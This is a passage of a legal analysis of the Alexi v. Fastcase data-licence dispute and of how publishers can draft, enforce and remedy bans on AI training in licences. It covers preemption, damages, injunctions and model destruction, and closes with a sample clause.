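Alexi argues that Fastcase gave up any objection by staying silent. Doble told Walters in October 2021 that Alexi was fully automating legal memos, and in 2023 Fastcase gave Doble an award for his AI tool. Alexi cites a rule that courts give great weight to conduct that one party has repeatedly accepted without objection. Fastcase answers that it accepted only an AI-assisted memo service. The award came before the chat products, and about nine months passed between the launch of ALR and the notice. That seems too short for silence to count as consent to ALR, though Fastcase was silent about Instant Memos for two years.

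In its notice, Fastcase accused Alexi of offering customers a competing research product, but did not mention chat, the end of human review or the display of cases. Alexi says it could not cure a breach that Fastcase had not described, and that it would have gone back to the public links if asked. Fastcase says Alexi knew which product it meant, denied any breach and changed nothing during the 30 days. The notice was probably clear enough about the research product, but it gave Alexi no chance to fix the display.

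Alexi says the motive was an option in the contract that let any company buying Alexi also buy Fastcase's whole archive of cases "with no restrictions". Clio discovered this days before it signed its $1 billion deal. On 20 October 2025 Walters asked Doble to give up the option for nothing and, by Alexi's account, warned that there "would be trouble" if he refused. The notice arrived seven days later.

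Fastcase disputes this story and says it would not matter if it were true. In *CorpCar v. Carey* (2024), the highest local court in Washington, D.C. held that a real breach justifies ending a contract even if the stated reason is a pretext, unless the party ending it caused the breach. Under that rule, Fastcase's motive is probably not a defence for the licensee. The history may still help a judge decide what "internal" meant, because if Fastcase had always read the word as it does now, it might have complained before a buyer for the company appeared.

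### The lawsuit so far

Alexi asked for an emergency order restoring its access. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reported that Judge Richard Leon refused in December 2025, writing that Alexi's claimed harm was "primarily economic". Alexi later withdrew its request for a longer-lasting order in return for a fast decision on who broke the contract. The judge set a hearing for 8 July 2026, with 20 minutes per side, according to LawNext. He does not appear to have published a ruling since then. Damages and Fastcase's trademark and trade secret claims will come later.

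### A limit on the licence or a promise

Fastcase can't sue Alexi under copyright law for copying the opinions, because nobody owns them. A publisher that licenses its own articles may be able to sue for both breach of contract and copyright infringement. American courts ask whether the broken term limits the licence or is a separate promise. If the licence covers only certain uses, a licensee that copies the work for another use has no permission and may be infringing. If the licensee broke a separate promise, such as a duty to send monthly reports, it still has permission to use the work, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

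Two appeals court rulings show when a licence term is a limit and when it is a promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a programmer gave away software for model railways on condition that anyone who changed it credited him and recorded the changes. The court treated those terms as limits, so he could claim infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players broke the game's terms by using a program that played for them. The court treated the ban on such programs as a promise, because cheating at a game is not one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner.

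Training involves copying, so a training ban can be a limit on the licence rather than a promise. The model clause for Like Company leaves unclear which it is. "Licensee shall not" suggests a promise, but the list of permitted uses and the reservation of all others suggest a limit. Stating that the licence does not extend to copying for training would remove most of the doubt. The duties to tag passages and answer complaints would remain promises however the parties worded them.

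A limit helps only if the use would infringe without a licence. If the judge agrees with *Bartz*, the publisher might have only its contract claim, so a careful drafter includes both a limit and a promise.

### When copyright displaces the contract

A developer accused of breaching a licence may argue that federal copyright law overrides the claim. The US Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and state law governs contracts. Judges disagree about when a promise not to copy creates such a right.

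*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for licensors. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc, and its consumer licence barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online for a fee. The appeals court in Chicago assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway, because it bound only the people who had accepted it.

The federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a lyrics site, had hidden a message in its transcriptions by varying the apostrophes, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius still lost, because the court held that the site's terms of use, as applied to this copying, gave it essentially the same right as copyright.

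In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, against X's terms. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, dismissed X's claims over the copying and sale. He reasoned that X's users own their posts and X has only a non-exclusive licence to them, so enforcing the terms would let X run a private copyright system over other people's writing. He also thought enforcement would prevent uses that copyright law allows, including fair use.

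Like Company owns its articles, so the point about users would not apply to it, but the point about fair use might. A developer could argue that a contractual ban on training removes a freedom that Congress chose to leave open. That argument is strongest against terms posted on a public website, and much weaker from a developer that negotiated a price, signed, and received a private feed.

Decisions on AI have so far dealt mostly with related claims. In the lawsuit over GitHub's Copilot, a federal judge in California dismissed several state-law claims in January 2024 as displaced by copyright law, but let the programmers continue with their claim that the companies had breached open-source licences. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed as displaced the misappropriation claims against OpenAI and Microsoft by news publishers, who were not suing on a signed licence. Reddit's suit against Anthropic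 rests on its user agreement and includes no copyright claim, so whether copyright law displaces contract claims matters a great deal there.

In its motion, Alexi doesn't argue that copyright law displaces the contract. It mentions that the opinions lack copyright only to support its reading of "publish". If it did argue displacement, Fastcase would have good answers, since it had a signed contract and supplied data for a fee. A drafter can strengthen a licence against that argument by adding obligations that copyright law doesn't impose, such as to pay, report, keep records and delete data.

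European law is more favourable to contracts on this point. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the owner of a database with no legal protection of its own may still restrict its use by contract. But EU law makes a clause unenforceable if it stops a research organisation from mining lawfully accessible text for scientific research. Commercial developers do not have this protection, so Like Company could enforce a training ban against them but not against a university laboratory.

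### Damages and agreed sums

Contract damages are meant to put the licensor where it would have been had the licensee kept its promise. A licensor rarely loses a measurable sale when a developer trains on its articles, so the most practical measure is the fee that the forbidden use would have cost:

damages = (price of a licence covering the actual use − price paid) × years of breach

Fastcase says that it gave Alexi a heavy discount for a narrow use. If a licence for a research platform would have cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), Fastcase lost $160,000 for each year of breach, the difference between that price and what Alexi paid. Alexi says that another company paid the same price as Alexi for a far broader licence that allowed a competing research platform. If that is right, the difference is zero. Alexi accepts that legal data became much more valuable between 2021 and 2025,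 so the loss also depends on the date used to price the licence.

Damages for infringement can be easier to calculate. Without proof of loss, an American court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum for 1,000 articles would be $750,000 if the court counted each as a separate work. The owner must generally have registered the works with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, which a small Hungarian news site probably has not done.

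The parties can instead agree in advance on the damages for a breach. American courts enforce the agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. Since late 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in breach of its limits. For Like Company, the defensible sum is the price of the training licence it declined to sell. If it would have charged $60,000, a court would probably enforce damages of $60,000 for each model trained, but probably not $5 million.

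### Injunctions, termination and destroyed models

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. Courts generally reserve it for harm that money cannot repair, and since 2006 even copyright owners who prove infringement have had to show such harm. Judge Leon's reason for refusing Alexi could also apply to licensors, since a publisher that sells training rights to some developers has put a price on them. A licensor has a stronger case when confidential material leaks, because no payment can make it secret again. A clause in which the parties agree that any breach causes irreparable harm may help, but it does not bind judges.

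A licensor can terminate without going to court, and termination caused most of the harm in this case. Fastcase stopped the feed a week after it sued, and Alexi says it has since laid off most of its staff. A licensor that supplies a live feed can therefore put heavy pressure on a licensee before any ruling on the alleged breach. However, stopping the feed may not stop the licensee from using data it already has. Fastcase complained in a June 2026 motion that Alexi was still doing so.

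Destruction of a trained model is the most severe remedy. US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them, and the New York Times has asked for this against OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, obtained a similar remedy in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had built with its users' photographs. That case concerned deceived consumers, whereas a judge in a licence dispute would weigh the cost of destruction against the licensor's loss. A court is unlikely to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because of a dispute over one newspaper's archive, particularly if the contract never mentioned destruction.

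Like Company could cover the main gaps in the Fastcase contract with a clause like this one, using illustrative figures:

> *Scope.* This licence does not cover copying an Article for training. *Notice.* A notice of breach must name the product, the conduct and the term broken. Licensee has 30 days to cure, and Licensor may send further notices about breaches it discovers later. *Suspension.* During those 30 days, Licensor may suspend only the part of the feed that the alleged breach concerns. *Training.* If Licensee trains a model on the Articles, it can cure the breach only by withdrawing that model within 90 days or by paying $60,000, the parties' estimate of the price of a training licence. *Consent.* Only a signed document can permit a use outside this licence, and delay in objecting is not consent.

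The training term is separate because a licensee can't undo a finished training run in 30 days. The choice to pay turns the ban into an option to buy training rights at a fixed price, so a publisher that wouldn't sell those rights at any price should leave that choice out.
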